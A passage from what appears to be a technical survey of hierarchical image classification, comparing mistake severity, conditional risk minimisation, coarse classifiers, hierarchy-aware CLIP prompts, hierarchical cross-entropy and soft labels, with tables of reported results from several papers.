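| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.275 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.921 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.140 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.094 | 0.839 | 0.723 | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.832 |
| ObjectNet | 0.522 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.968 |

Across all 75 models, severity is a far better predictor than ImageNet accuracy on every collection except ImageNet-v2. Within a family, the two predict about equally well, except that severity is clearly better for vision-language models on ImageNet-A. The prediction errors follow the same pattern. On ObjectNet, a straight line fitted to ImageNet accuracy has an average error of 0.178 across all the models (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.048 for a line fitted to severity. For vision-only models, the average errors are 0.068 with accuracy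 and 0.065 with severity.

Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from separating the two families. Vision-language models do better on unusual pictures than their ImageNet accuracy suggests, and they also have lower severities, so both families fall close to one line when plotted by severity. Any other property that differed between the families in the right direction would help in the same way. One candidate is the variety of their training data, which other researchers have linked to accuracy on unusual pictures. ImageNet-A also favours the vision-language models, because its photographs were chosen for being misclassified by a network trained on ImageNet. The 75 models aren't all independent, since the list appears to include several of OpenAI's networks twice, once from each of two software packages.

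Shi and colleagues suggest why mistake severity might predict accuracy on unusual pictures. A network that recognises ostriches by their long necks and legs will tend to confuse them with flamingos or cranes, and a drawing of an ostrich still shows those features. If a network relies instead on the grass behind the ostrich, it may label the bird a lion, and it will fail when the grass is missing.

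Shi and colleagues illustrate the idea with artificial data. Four classes form two pairs of siblings, and each example has two useful features. The first feature has average values of 1 and 3 for one pair and 15 and 17 for the other, so a model that relies on it mostly confuses siblings. The second has average values of 1 and 17 for the first pair and 7 and 21 for the other, so neighbouring values always belong to different pairs. On ordinary test data, the model trained on the second feature had an error of 14 per cent and a mean distance of 2.0, compared with 33 per cent and about 1.0 for the model trained on the first. When the second feature was removed from the test data, the error of the model that relied on it rose to 75 per cent, no better than guessing among four classes. The other model's error barely changed, at 32 per cent.

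The simulation shows that a less accurate model can make milder mistakes and handle a change in the data better. But Shi and colleagues chose which feature followed the hierarchy and which one disappeared. The explanation applies to real networks only if the features shared by related classes are the ones still present in unusual pictures. That is plausible for an ostrich's neck, but the correlations across models don't test it directly.

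### Wrong labels and second objects

Faulty labels could also keep severity from falling as networks improve. The photograph labelled "vizsla" also shows a moped. The answer "moped" names something in the picture but counts as a severe mistake, because the smallest category that contains both dogs and vehicles is near the top of the tree.

Hilfiker and colleagues expect such cases to average out when networks are ranked by an average over all images, and they may well be right. But mistake severity is measured only on the mistakes, so a fixed number of faulty cases makes up a growing share of them as networks improve. If 3 per cent of photographs produce a false "mistake" of this kind, they account for a tenth of the mistakes when the error rate is 30 per cent and almost a third when it is 10 per cent.

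To see how this could hide progress, suppose that an older and a newer network both name an unlabelled second object in the same 40 of every 1,000 photographs, and that these mistakes have a mean height of 9.

| | Older network | Newer network |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 260 | 60 |
| Mean height of real mistakes | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Second objects, at height 9 | 40 | 40 |
| Measured severity | 7.27 | 7.20 |

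The newer network's real mistakes are a full level milder, but the measured severity hardly changes. If the network made no real mistakes, the measured severity would rise to 9.

Some label faults lower the mean instead. An annotator who confuses two similar dog breeds creates false mistakes of low height, and so do classes that overlap in meaning. The net effect depends on how many faults there are of each kind and how far apart the classes are.

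Two studies suggest that such faults are common enough to matter. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top ImageNet models. They used a version of the test that accepts several correct labels per photograph, so a model was often no longer marked wrong for naming a second object. Even then, nearly half of the answers counted as mistakes were acceptable, while about 40 per cent were obviously wrong.

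A year later, Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of sorting in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* and applied it to more than 900 models. They found that the share of severe errors fell markedly as top-1 accuracy rose. We would expect this if label faults had been hiding a decline. But their severe errors are broadly those left after sorting out milder types, such as naming a second object in the image or confusing similar classes. This different definition of severity may explain part of their disagreement with Bertinetto and colleagues.

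A direct test would keep LCA height as the measure of severity and change only the labels. For each photograph, the tester would list every class that fits and measure the height between the network's answer and the nearest of those classes. An answer of "moped" for the photograph of the vizsla would count as correct. If label faults explain the flat trend, severity should fall faster as accuracy rises under the new labels than under the original ones.

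## Reducing severity without retraining

The severity of a network's mistakes depends partly on the rule that turns its probabilities into a prediction. Most classifiers predict the most probable class, but a user can replace that rule without changing the network. The simplest replacement is conditional risk minimisation (CRM), which predicts the class with the lowest expected distance from the true class in the hierarchy.

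### Conditional risk minimisation

CRM uses the same table of LCA heights as the scoring. Let $C_{kj}$ be the height for classes $k$ and $j$, and $p_j$ the network's probability for class $j$. The expected distance, or risk, of answering $k$ is

$$R(k) = \sum_j C_{kj}\,p_j$$

and CRM answers with the class that has the lowest risk. This is the calculation that favoured "bus" (1.11) over "rose" (1.18) for the blurred photograph. With 608 classes, it takes about 370,000 multiplications per image.

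Conditional risk minimisation (CRM) comes from classical decision theory. Deng and colleagues tried a version of it on image classifiers in 2010, and Karthik and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2021 without claiming a new algorithm. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, no other way of choosing a single class gives a lower average hierarchical distance over all predictions. CRM doesn't directly minimise mistake severity, which is averaged over the mistakes alone.

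CRM often leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged. Karthik and colleagues prove that it keeps the most probable class whenever that class has a probability above 0.5, whatever the shape of the tree. Let $i$ be that class, $j$ any other class, and $h$ the height of their lowest common ancestor.

1. Any class outside the part of the tree below that ancestor is equally far from $i$ and $j$. These classes add the same amount to both risks, so we can ignore them.
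2. Inside that part, no two classes are more than $h$ apart. The other classes have a total probability of at most $1-p_i$, so they add at most $h(1-p_i)$ to the risk of answering $i$.
3. Class $i$ is at distance $h$ from $j$, so it alone adds $h\,p_i$ to the risk of answering $j$.

Subtracting gives

$$R(j) - R(i) \;\ge\; h\,p_i - h(1-p_i) = h(2p_i - 1)$$

which is positive when $p_i$ is above 0.5.

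The same steps give the slightly stronger result that class $i$ beats $j$ whenever $i$ has more than half of the probability in the smallest category that contains both. If a network gives "husky" a probability of 0.20 and all other dogs together 0.15, CRM will never switch from "husky" to another breed, though it may switch to a cat or a truck.

The theorem requires a distance that is the same in both directions, but CRM works with any table of penalties. For example, if the penalty is 20 for a missed malignancy and 5 for a false alarm, CRM predicts "malignant" once the probability of malignancy passes 0.2, even though "benign" is still far more likely at that point.

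### Small gains at the top, large gains below

Karthik and colleagues found that CRM slightly reduced the average distance of the top answer and greatly reduced distance@k, with almost no loss of accuracy. They presented most of these results as graphs. *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2023) gives exact figures for a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy, averaged over five runs.

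| Dataset and rule | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Average hierarchical distance | Distance@5 | Distance@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist-19, most probable class | 36.44 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 1.97 | 3.25 |
| iNaturalist-19, CRM | 36.51 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| tieredImageNet-H, most probable class | 30.64 | 7.07 | 2.17 | 5.70 | 7.25 |
| tieredImageNet-H, CRM | 30.56 | 7.01 | 2.14 | 4.93 | 6.11 |

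The average distance of the top answer falls by only 1 or 2 per cent. The theorem helps explain this, because deep networks give their top class more than half of the probability for many images. CRM can have more effect on unclear images. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* argues that the choice of rule matters more as images become more ambiguous, and illustrates this by blurring photographs.

CRM changes the ranking below the top class even when the network is confident. Suppose the classes are husky, beagle, Siamese, Burmese, minivan and truck, and a network gives "husky" 0.90, "truck" 0.06 and the other four 0.01 each. "Truck" ranks second by probability, but its risk is 2.80, against 1.15 for "beagle" and 2.04 for each cat, so CRM moves it to fifth. Because "husky" has most of the probability, CRM ranks the other classes roughly by their distance from it in the tree.

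Much of the improvement in distance@k therefore comes from the tree. When Karthik and colleagues randomly reassigned the classes to the leaves, CRM still reduced distance@k drastically, so the reduction is not evidence that the network had learned the categories. On tieredImageNet-H, five networks trained in different ways had distance@20 values ranging from 6.86 to 7.25 before CRM, and all had a value of 6.11 after it.

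### Why CRM needs calibrated probabilities

CRM multiplies distances by probabilities, so it can go wrong if the probabilities are too extreme or too even, even when their order is right. Doubling all of a network's scores before the softmax keeps the order but makes the probabilities more extreme. For the blurred photograph, "rose" would rise from 0.40 to 0.49 and "bus" would fall from 0.31 to 0.29. The risks would be 1.03 for "rose" and 1.20 for "bus", so the prediction would change back to "rose".

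Probabilities that are too even are a worse problem. If they were all equal, CRM would choose the class with the lowest mean distance to the others, whatever the photograph showed. In the small uneven tree with the goldfish and the jellyfish, that class would be dog or cat.

Jain and colleagues report something similar for a network trained on tieredImageNet-H with soft labels at β = 4, whose predicted probabilities were far too low. CRM raised its error from 38.99 to 82.72 per cent and its severity from 6.60 to 7.54. CRM did even worse with the method of Barz and Denzler, which places images and classes in a shared space. The table lists an error of 83.55 per cent after CRM, but the listed severity of 11.94 and average distance of 11.92 imply an error of about 99.8 per cent. A classifier that gave every photograph the same label would have this error, since it would be right for only one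 of the 608 classes.

Ordinary cross-entropy networks are usually safer to use with CRM. Karthik and colleagues grouped predictions by predicted probability and averaged the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups. The average gap was 1.61 percentage points on tieredImageNet-H and 4.32 on iNaturalist-19. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on validation images, reduced the iNaturalist-19 gap to 1.42. It can't change which class is most probable, but it can change which class CRM chooses, so a user should apply it before CRM.

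### Adding a coarse classifier

CRM can only use the information already in the network's probabilities. Jain and colleagues add information by training a second network to recognise only the classes' parent categories. On iNaturalist-19, this second network chooses among 72 categories instead of 1,010 species. It has to be trained, but the original network stays unchanged.

To combine the two, they multiply the fine network's probability $q_i$ for each class by the coarse network's probability $r$ for its parent, then rescale the products to add up to 1:

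$$s_i = \frac{q_i\, r_{\text{parent}(i)}}{\sum_j q_j\, r_{\text{parent}(j)}}$$

Suppose a coarse network assigns the blurred photograph a probability of 0.3 for "flower" and 0.7 for "vehicle". The product for "rose" is 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 and that for "bus" is 0.31 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22, so the answer changes to "bus".

Jain and colleagues prove that if the coarse network ranks the correct parent first, the probability of the true class can't fall. The divisor in the formula is a weighted average of the coarse probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which belongs to the true parent. The true class's probability is therefore multiplied by at least 1. The top prediction can still be wrong, because siblings share the same multiplier and keep their order. If the fine network ranks "husky" below "beagle" for a photo of a husky, "husky" stays below. If the coarse network is wrong, it can also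 turn a correct answer into a mistake.

The table gives the results on iNaturalist-19. "Own totals" means that the parent probabilities are sums of the fine network's own probabilities, with no second network.

| Method | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Average hierarchical distance | Distance@5 | Distance@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own totals | 36.36 | 2.36 | 0.86 | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Coarse network | 35.33 | 2.15 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 2.19 |
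| Coarse network and CRM | 35.42 | 2.14 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

Reweighting by the network's own totals improves the ranking but barely affects the top answer. The separate network improves both. Per 1,000 photographs, it reduces the number of mistakes by 11 and their total distance by about 111. Even if all the avoided mistakes had the greatest possible height of 7, they would account for only about 78 of the 111, so the remaining mistakes must also have become milder.

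On tieredImageNet-H, the coarse network lowered the error from 30.64 to 29.81 per cent and the severity from 7.07 to 6.95. On iNaturalist-19, it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points and reduced severity by 0.18 to 0.30 across all nine architectures that Jain and colleagues tried. CRM reduced severity by 0.03 to 0.10 on the same networks. Some of the advantage may come simply from using two networks, since combining networks often improves accuracy. The paper doesn't report a fairer comparison with two species networks averaged together.

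The coarse network helps most when detailed labels are scarce. When only ten photographs per species had detailed labels but every photograph had a broad one, it raised the accuracy of an ordinary species network from 24.79 to 33.33 per cent and cut its mistake severity from 3.12 to 1.82. The best combination, which also used the broad labels and unlabelled images to train the species network, reached 55.13 per cent accuracy. The paper says this required detailed labels for 0.5 per cent of the images, but 10,100 out of 187,385 is 5.4 per cent.

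Reweighting can make predictions worse if the coarse probabilities are poor. *MYOPIA* (2026) tests a related method, CHiLS, on a frozen CLIP model, using CLIP's own scores for the broad categories. Accuracy rose from 18.9 to 19.8 per cent on traffic signs but fell from 89.0 to 79.0 per cent on the everyday objects of CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits it fell from 21.6 to 10.8 per cent, which is about chance level for ten classes. The digit tree first splits by number of loops, which is hard to describe in a short caption, and *MYOPIA* suggests that this may explain part of the drop.

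### Answering with a broader category

All these methods have to name one of the original classes. If a network can't tell three dog breeds apart, "dog" may be a more useful answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) proposes a rule for this called Climbing. It applies temperature scaling, starts at the most probable class and moves up the tree until it reaches a category whose total probability meets a chosen threshold.

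One of their examples is a photograph of a Labrador. The network's top class is "golden retriever", with a probability of only 0.29. The categories above it are "retriever" at 0.43, "sporting dog" at 0.59 and "hunting dog" at 0.85. The answer is "retriever" with a threshold of 0.4 and "hunting dog" with a threshold of 0.8. Both are correct, but "hunting dog" is less informative.

For path length, the best answer is always the deepest node with a probability above 0.5, as *To Each Metric Its Decoding* explains. Moving from a category down to one of its children brings the answer one step closer to the truth if that child contains the true class, and takes it one step further away if not. If the child has probability $P$, the expected change in path length is $1 - 2P$, so moving down shortens the expected path only when $P$ is above 0.5. For the blurred photograph, the best answer is "vehicle",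 at 0.58.

Allowing broad answers changes what counts as a mistake. Goren and colleagues count the true class and all its ancestors as correct, so a classifier could get everything right by always answering with the root. They therefore also report coverage, which measures how specific the answers are. For a category with $n$ of the $N$ classes below it, coverage is

$$1 - \frac{\log n}{\log N}$$

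Coverage is 1 for a single class and 0 for the root. With 1,000 classes, a category containing ten of them has a coverage of about 0.67.

Mistake severity becomes misleading under this definition. If the earlier classifier with 20 mistakes at each height from 1 to 5 replaced its sibling confusions with the correct parent category, its severity would rise from 3.0 to 3.5, although nothing had got worse. Scoring broad answers by LCA height doesn't work well either, because "dog" and "beagle" get the same penalty when the image shows a husky. Path length gives "dog" a penalty of 1 and "beagle" 2.

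A tester who leaves some answers out of the severity average should report how many. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports the number of answers it classes as unresolved, which it counts as wrong for accuracy but leaves out of the severity average.

Goren and colleagues tested Climbing on 1,115 ImageNet models. They measured the error at every level of coverage and took the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. Multiplied by 1,000, the mean area was 42.27 for models that refused to answer when unsure, 39.99 for an older rule that picks the most specific category above the threshold, and 36.51 for Climbing. But only Climbing used temperature scaling in that comparison. When all three used it, the means were 41.16, 37.21 and 36.51, as reported in an appendix. Most of Climbing's lead over the older rule therefore came from temperature scaling.

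A user can also choose the accuracy in advance. The method takes a set of labelled images, finds the lowest threshold that would have made each answer correct, and sorts these thresholds. For a target of 95 per cent, it uses the value that 95 per cent of them don't exceed. In tests with 5,000 labelled images, the average model had a coverage of 0.87 at a target of 90 per cent, 0.76 at 95 per cent and 0.40 at 99 per cent. A typical answer covers about five classes at a coverage of 0.76 and about 63 at 0.40.

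### Better descriptions for CLIP

CLIP compares photographs with text descriptions of the classes, so a user can also change those descriptions. Liang and Davis (2025) use the class tree to write them in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts*.

They ask a language model, GPT-3.5, two kinds of question about each class. The first kind is about how the class differs in appearance from its siblings and from the siblings of its ancestors. For example, they compare a cleaver with a letter opener, which is another knife, and with power tools as a group. The second kind mentions an ancestor, as in "cleaver (a type of knife)", which also clarifies ambiguous names. Without such a hint, GPT-3.5 sometimes confused the class "hay" with the greeting "hey". CLIP converts each answer into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents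 the class.

The table compares this method with CLIP's standard descriptions, with CRM applied to standard CLIP, and with CuPL, which prompts a language model with questions written by hand for each dataset. Each cell gives accuracy (%), mistake severity and average hierarchical distance, in that order.

| Dataset (tree height) | CLIP | CLIP with CRM | CuPL | Hierarchy-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
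| Food-101, dishes (4) | 93.86 / 2.45 / 0.15 | 93.87 / 2.42 / 0.15 | 93.06 / 2.42 / 0.17 | 93.86 / 2.42 / 0.15 |
| UCF-101, human actions (3) | 77.50 / 1.59 / 0.36 | 77.37 / 1.57 / 0.36 | 77.21 / 1.68 / 0.38 | 79.78 / 1.59 / 0.32 |
| CUB-200, birds (3) | 62.93 / 1.22 / 0.45 | 63.05 / 1.20 / 0.44 | 66.98 / 1.21 / 0.40 | 66.90 / 1.19 / 0.40 |
| SUN-324, scenes (4) | 70.08 / 1.66 / 0.50 | 70.28 / 1.60 / 0.48 | 73.17 / 1.54 / 0.41 | 74.78 / 1.55 / 0.39 |
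| ImageNet, 998 classes (13) | 76.58 / 5.46 / 1.28 | 76.46 / 5.39 / 1.27 | 76.53 / 5.42 / 1.27 | 77.12 / 5.38 / 1.23 |

The hierarchy-aware descriptions have or tie for the lowest average distance on all five datasets. Much of the gain comes from higher accuracy. On UCF-101, severity is the same as for standard CLIP, so the whole improvement comes from making fewer mistakes.

The results on SUN-324 are less clear-cut. The hierarchy-aware method makes fewer mistakes overall than CuPL, but Liang and Davis report that it makes slightly more mistakes of height 4, the most severe kind.

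The type of question also affects the results. With only the comparisons between siblings, severity on the ImageNet validation images fell from 5.28 to 4.96, but accuracy dropped from 77.46 to 68.35 per cent and the average distance rose from 1.19 to 1.57. Many of the resulting descriptions name both classes, which may make siblings harder for CLIP to separate.

The gain on ImageNet is so small that it depends on which language model generates the descriptions. With descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy was 76.45 per cent, slightly below standard CLIP, although severity was 5.36 and the average distance was 1.26.

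CRM needs an adjustment to work with CLIP. CLIP's raw scores for how well a photograph matches a description lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes the softmax could never give any class a probability above about 0.7 per cent. Liang and Davis multiply the scores by 100 before applying the softmax, as CLIP's own software does.

### Which option to use

When an existing network must give a single answer, temperature scaling followed by CRM is a first step that takes little compute. It needs some labelled validation images, which should also be used to check that accuracy hasn't collapsed.

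CRM is also useful for listing similar alternatives, such as species to compare with a plant. It is a poor choice for listing everything the network may have detected, because it moves an unrelated second object down the list.

A coarse classifier is worth training if broad labels are plentiful and expert labels are expensive. Climbing is better if a doctor or a ranger can act on a broad answer, with the threshold set for the accuracy they need. Hierarchy-aware descriptions suit CLIP users who have no labelled training images, though even a small labelled test set would help them choose between language models.

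## Training with hierarchical losses and soft labels

Conditional risk minimisation (CRM) uses the class hierarchy only after training, so it can't change what the network has learned. Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two ways of using the hierarchy during training, hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) and soft labels. Both work with an ordinary network, and each has one parameter that sets how much the hierarchy matters.

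### Hierarchical cross-entropy

HXE, already introduced as a score, splits the probability of a class into steps down the tree. On the six-class tree of dogs, cats and vehicles, the probability of a husky is

$$P(\text{husky}) = P(\text{animal}) \times P(\text{dog}\mid\text{animal}) \times P(\text{husky}\mid\text{dog})$$

where the bar means "given". Each conditional probability is a ratio of two totals. For example, $P(\text{dog}\mid\text{animal})$ is the network's total probability for the dogs divided by its total for all four animals. When we multiply the three factors, the totals cancel and leave the probability of "husky".

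Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of three terms, one per step, which together equal the ordinary cross-entropy. HXE multiplies each term by $e^{-\alpha\,\text{depth}}$, where the depth is that of the node at the end of the step:

$$\text{HXE} = -e^{-\alpha}\ln P(\text{animal}) - e^{-2\alpha}\ln P(\text{dog}\mid\text{animal}) - e^{-3\alpha}\ln P(\text{husky}\mid\text{dog})$$

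With α = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy, and with a positive α the weights shrink towards the leaves.

Suppose a network gives a husky photograph a probability of 0.6 for "husky" and 0.4 for one wrong class. Only one of the three steps then has a probability below 1, and which step that is depends on the wrong class.

| Class with the other 0.4 | Step with probability 0.6 | Loss, α = 0 | Loss, α = 0.5 |
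|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | dog to husky | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Siamese | animal to dog | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| truck | thing to animal | 0.51 | 0.31 |

HXE with α = 0.5 is 2.7 times as high for the truck as for the beagle.

The weights also change how strongly training lowers the score of each wrong class. Suppose the correct class is "husky", and the network gives it a probability of 0.6 and gives "beagle" and "truck" 0.2 each. Cross-entropy pushes both wrong scores down equally hard, while HXE with α = 0.5 pushes "truck" down almost five times as hard as "beagle".

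A very large α puts almost all the weight on the first step, so the network would learn to separate animals from vehicles but get hardly any training on telling breeds apart. How large is too large depends on the depth of the tree. On iNaturalist-19, where every species is seven steps below the root, the last step has 55 per cent of the first step's weight at α = 0.1 and 5 per cent at α = 0.5. For a class 12 steps down in tieredImageNet-H, the last step has 0.4 per cent of the first step's weight at α = 0.5.

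HXE also doesn't match LCA height exactly on an uneven tree, because its weights depend on depth. Mistaking a minivan for a truck and a husky for a beagle both have severity 1, but the minivan is two steps below the root and the husky is deeper. If the network gives the minivan a probability of 0.6 and the truck 0.4, the loss at α = 0.5 is 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the same split between the husky and the beagle.

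A network can also output the conditional probabilities directly, with a separate softmax for each group of siblings. Bertinetto and colleagues tried this and found that a single softmax over all the classes gave better results on every measure. With a single softmax, the trained network also doesn't need the tree to make a prediction.

### Soft labels

In ordinary training, the target for a husky photograph is 1 for "husky" and 0 for everything else. Soft labels spread the target over all the classes. For true class $C$, the target for class $A$ is

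$$y_A = \frac{e^{-\beta\,d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta\,d(B,C)}}$$

where $d$ is the LCA height divided by the height of the whole tree, so it runs from 0 to 1. The loss is the usual cross-entropy against this target, $-\sum_A y_A \ln p_A$. The table gives the target for a husky on the six-class tree.

| Class | Distance from husky | Target, β = 30 | Target, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.695 |
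| beagle | 1/3 | 0.00005 | 0.183 |
| Siamese, Burmese | 2/3 | almost 0 | 0.048 each |
| minivan, truck | 1 | almost 0 | 0.013 each |

As β grows, the target approaches the usual one-hot label and the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy. At β = 0, each of the six classes gets a probability of one sixth, so the target contains no information about the correct class.

The formula applies the same spread to every husky, however clear the photograph, although Bertinetto and colleagues suggest that the spread could represent the doubt a person would feel when labelling similar classes. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the target, so at β = 4 training leads the network to give even an unmistakable husky a probability of 0.695. HXE, by contrast, is lowest when the network gives the husky a probability of 1.

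A given β softens the labels much more when there are many classes. At β = 4, even the most distant class gets $e^{-4}$, or 0.018, times the true class's target. iNaturalist-19 has 1,009 wrong species for each image, so the true species' target is at most 1/(1 + 1,009 × 0.018), about 5 per cent. Another species in the same genus gets more than half as much. The targets for related species therefore differ by a few percentage points at most, which probably explains why soft labels at β = 4 produced so many confusions within a genus.

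Soft labels can also change which class a network ranks first. If a network learns its targets perfectly, its output for an ambiguous photograph is the average of the targets for the possible true classes, weighted by each class's probability. In the earlier example of the blurred photograph, "rose" is the most probable class and "bus" the second. At β = 4 the network would still rank "rose" first, with 0.35 against 0.30 for "bus", but at β = 1 it would rank "bus" first, with 0.268 against 0.267 for "rose".

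CRM also gives the answer "bus". For small β, $e^{-\beta d}$ is close to $1-\beta d$, so on a regular tree the class with the lowest expected distance gets the highest output. But the soft-label network has to learn this answer from tiny differences in probability, while CRM can calculate it from an ordinary network's output.

### The comparison on two trees

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods on tieredImageNet-H and iNaturalist-19. They started with a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 200,000 steps, with 256 photographs per step. They adjusted the network's weights with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate (step size) of 0.00001 for most methods. Since tieredImageNet-H is a subset of ImageNet, the earlier training may have included some of its test photographs. That would make all the error rates on tieredImageNet-H lower than they would be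 on new photographs.

They compared their methods with cross-entropy and three rivals:

- The classifier from YOLO-v2, an object detector, outputs a conditional probability for each step down the tree and gives every step the same weight.
- DeViSE trains the network to reproduce word vectors, lists of numbers learned from how the class names occur in text.
- The method of Barz and Denzler places the classes in a space where similarity follows LCA height, and trains the network to place each photograph near its class.

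Bertinetto and colleagues made a reasonable effort to get good results from the competing methods. For DeViSE, they used newer word vectors, added a layer, searched for good training settings and started from a network already trained on the same dataset. They didn't test DeViSE on iNaturalist-19 because its species labels don't appear in the text used to train the word vectors.

To choose among each network's saved states, they discarded the first 50,000 steps and fitted a smooth curve to the validation loss. They then averaged the results from the epoch at the curve's minimum and the four epochs around it. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.9 and β from 4 to 30 on the validation images. For the final test, they picked two settings of each method, one with an error close to cross-entropy's and one with low severity.

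These are the results on tieredImageNet-H:

| Method | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Average hierarchical distance | Distance@5 | Distance@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.58 | 6.97 | 2.20 | 5.63 | 7.05 |
| Barz and Denzler | 41.53 | 6.69 | 2.78 | 5.13 | 6.21 |
| YOLO-v2 | 34.24 | 6.94 | 2.38 | 5.82 | 7.40 |
| DeViSE | 36.27 | 6.92 | 2.51 | 5.58 | 6.99 |
| HXE, α = 0.2 | 32.31 | 6.87 | 2.22 | 5.53 | 6.89 |
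| HXE, α = 0.5 | 37.24 | 6.58 | 2.45 | 5.44 | 6.14 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.72 | 6.98 | 2.21 | 5.62 | 7.04 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29 | 6.62 | 2.47 | 5.19 | 6.26 |

And these are the results on iNaturalist-19:

| Method | Top-1 error (%) | Mistake severity | Average hierarchical distance | Distance@5 | Distance@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.04 | 2.43 | 1.07 | 1.91 | 2.87 |
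| Barz and Denzler | 60.11 | 2.11 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 2.01 |
| YOLO-v2 | 45.00 | 2.36 | 1.06 | 1.81 | 2.73 |
| HXE, α = 0.1 | 44.01 | 2.33 | 1.03 | 1.79 | 2.70 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 52.06 | 2.16 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 2.30 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00 | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.58 | 2.29 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54 | 2.10 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 1.99 |

On tieredImageNet-H, every method with a clearly lower severity than cross-entropy has a higher error, and none has a lower average distance over all images. With α = 0.5, HXE reduces severity by 6 per cent but increases the error by 18 per cent. Per 1,000 photographs, it makes 57 more mistakes and increases the total distance by 249 units, or about 4.4 per extra mistake. Adding mistakes this mild lowers the mean severity even if the original mistakes are unchanged, so the drop in severity is poor evidence of an improvement. Soft labels with β = 5 give almost the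 same result.

The results on iNaturalist-19 are more encouraging. HXE with α = 0.1 has the same error as cross-entropy but lowers mistake severity from 2.43 to 2.33. Soft labels with β = 30 do almost as well. Both reduce the average distance from 1.07 to 1.03. Extra mild mistakes can't explain these improvements, because the total number of mistakes didn't increase.

### How well the gains hold up

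The gain on iNaturalist-19 is small, and the paper's confidence intervals make it look more certain than it is. Bertinetto and colleagues calculated them from five neighbouring epochs of training, so they reflect variation within one training run. Results could vary more between runs trained from scratch.

A later experiment by Karthik and colleagues suggests how much more. They trained networks on soft labels with β as high as 200, where the target for a related species is less than a billionth of that for the true one, so the loss is practically identical to cross-entropy. Yet the average distance was 0.999 with β = 200 and 0.960 with cross-entropy, a gap as large as the gain from HXE. Dividing by the error rates gives severities of 2.42 and 2.38. The 0.10 drop in severity with HXE is about twice that difference, so it may be real, but confirming it would take several independent runs.

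The advantage of soft labels disappeared as the cross-entropy baseline improved. Karthik and colleagues got better results from all the methods by cropping the original photographs instead of shrinking them first, and Garg and colleagues later reported an even stronger baseline. The table compares cross-entropy with soft labels at β = 30 on iNaturalist-19.

| Experiment | Cross-entropy: error (%) | Cross-entropy: average distance | Soft labels: error (%) | Soft labels: average distance |
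|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertinetto and colleagues | 44.04 | 1.07 | 44.00 | 1.03 |
| Karthik and colleagues | 40.38 | 0.96 | 41.81 | 0.98 |
| Garg and colleagues | 36.44 | 0.87 | 41.67 | 0.97 |

On tieredImageNet-H, soft labels at β = 30 still make almost no difference. Garg and colleagues report an error of 30.53 per cent and a severity of 7.05 for soft labels, compared with 30.64 per cent and 7.07 for the cross-entropy network of Jain and colleagues.

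Soft labels improve the ranking below the top answer. In the experiment by Karthik and colleagues, soft labels lowered distance@20 on iNaturalist-19 from 2.84 to 2.27. But CRM gave an ordinary cross-entropy network a lower distance@20 than that without retraining, so a better ranking is a weak reason to train with soft labels.

### What training does to the probabilities

Karthik and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error, the gap between predicted probability and accuracy, for networks trained with the hierarchy. The table gives this error in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling.

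| Training | tieredImageNet-H: before | tieredImageNet-H: after | iNaturalist-19: before | iNaturalist-19: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 | 4.32 | 1.42 |
| HXE, α = 0.2 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 4.37 | 1.50 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 3.95 | 2.61 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| HXE, α = 0.6 | 6.25 | 3.28 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| Soft labels, β = 15 | 7.05 | 4.79 | 34.64 | 16.63 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 58.99 | 10.92 | 24.53 | 17.20 |
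| Soft labels, β = 4 | 57.16 | 11.12 | 19.29 | 11.46 |

Karthik and colleagues' description of the hierarchical methods in general as severely miscalibrated is true of soft labels but not of HXE, which is about as well calibrated as cross-entropy at α = 0.2 and only modestly worse at higher settings. The HXE results fit the proof by Hilfiker and colleagues that the true probabilities minimise the expected HXE for every α.

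The soft-label figures are largely a result of the targets. With 608 classes and β = 5, the target for the true class can't exceed 20 per cent, and it is lower if any wrong class is closer than the maximum distance. A network that learns these targets well will assign very low probabilities to its predictions, even though it classifies more than six in ten photographs correctly.

On iNaturalist-19 the calibration error falls as β gets smaller, but this doesn't mean the network is better. At β = 4 it is right for only about a quarter of the photographs, so the very low probability it gives its prediction is closer to its accuracy.

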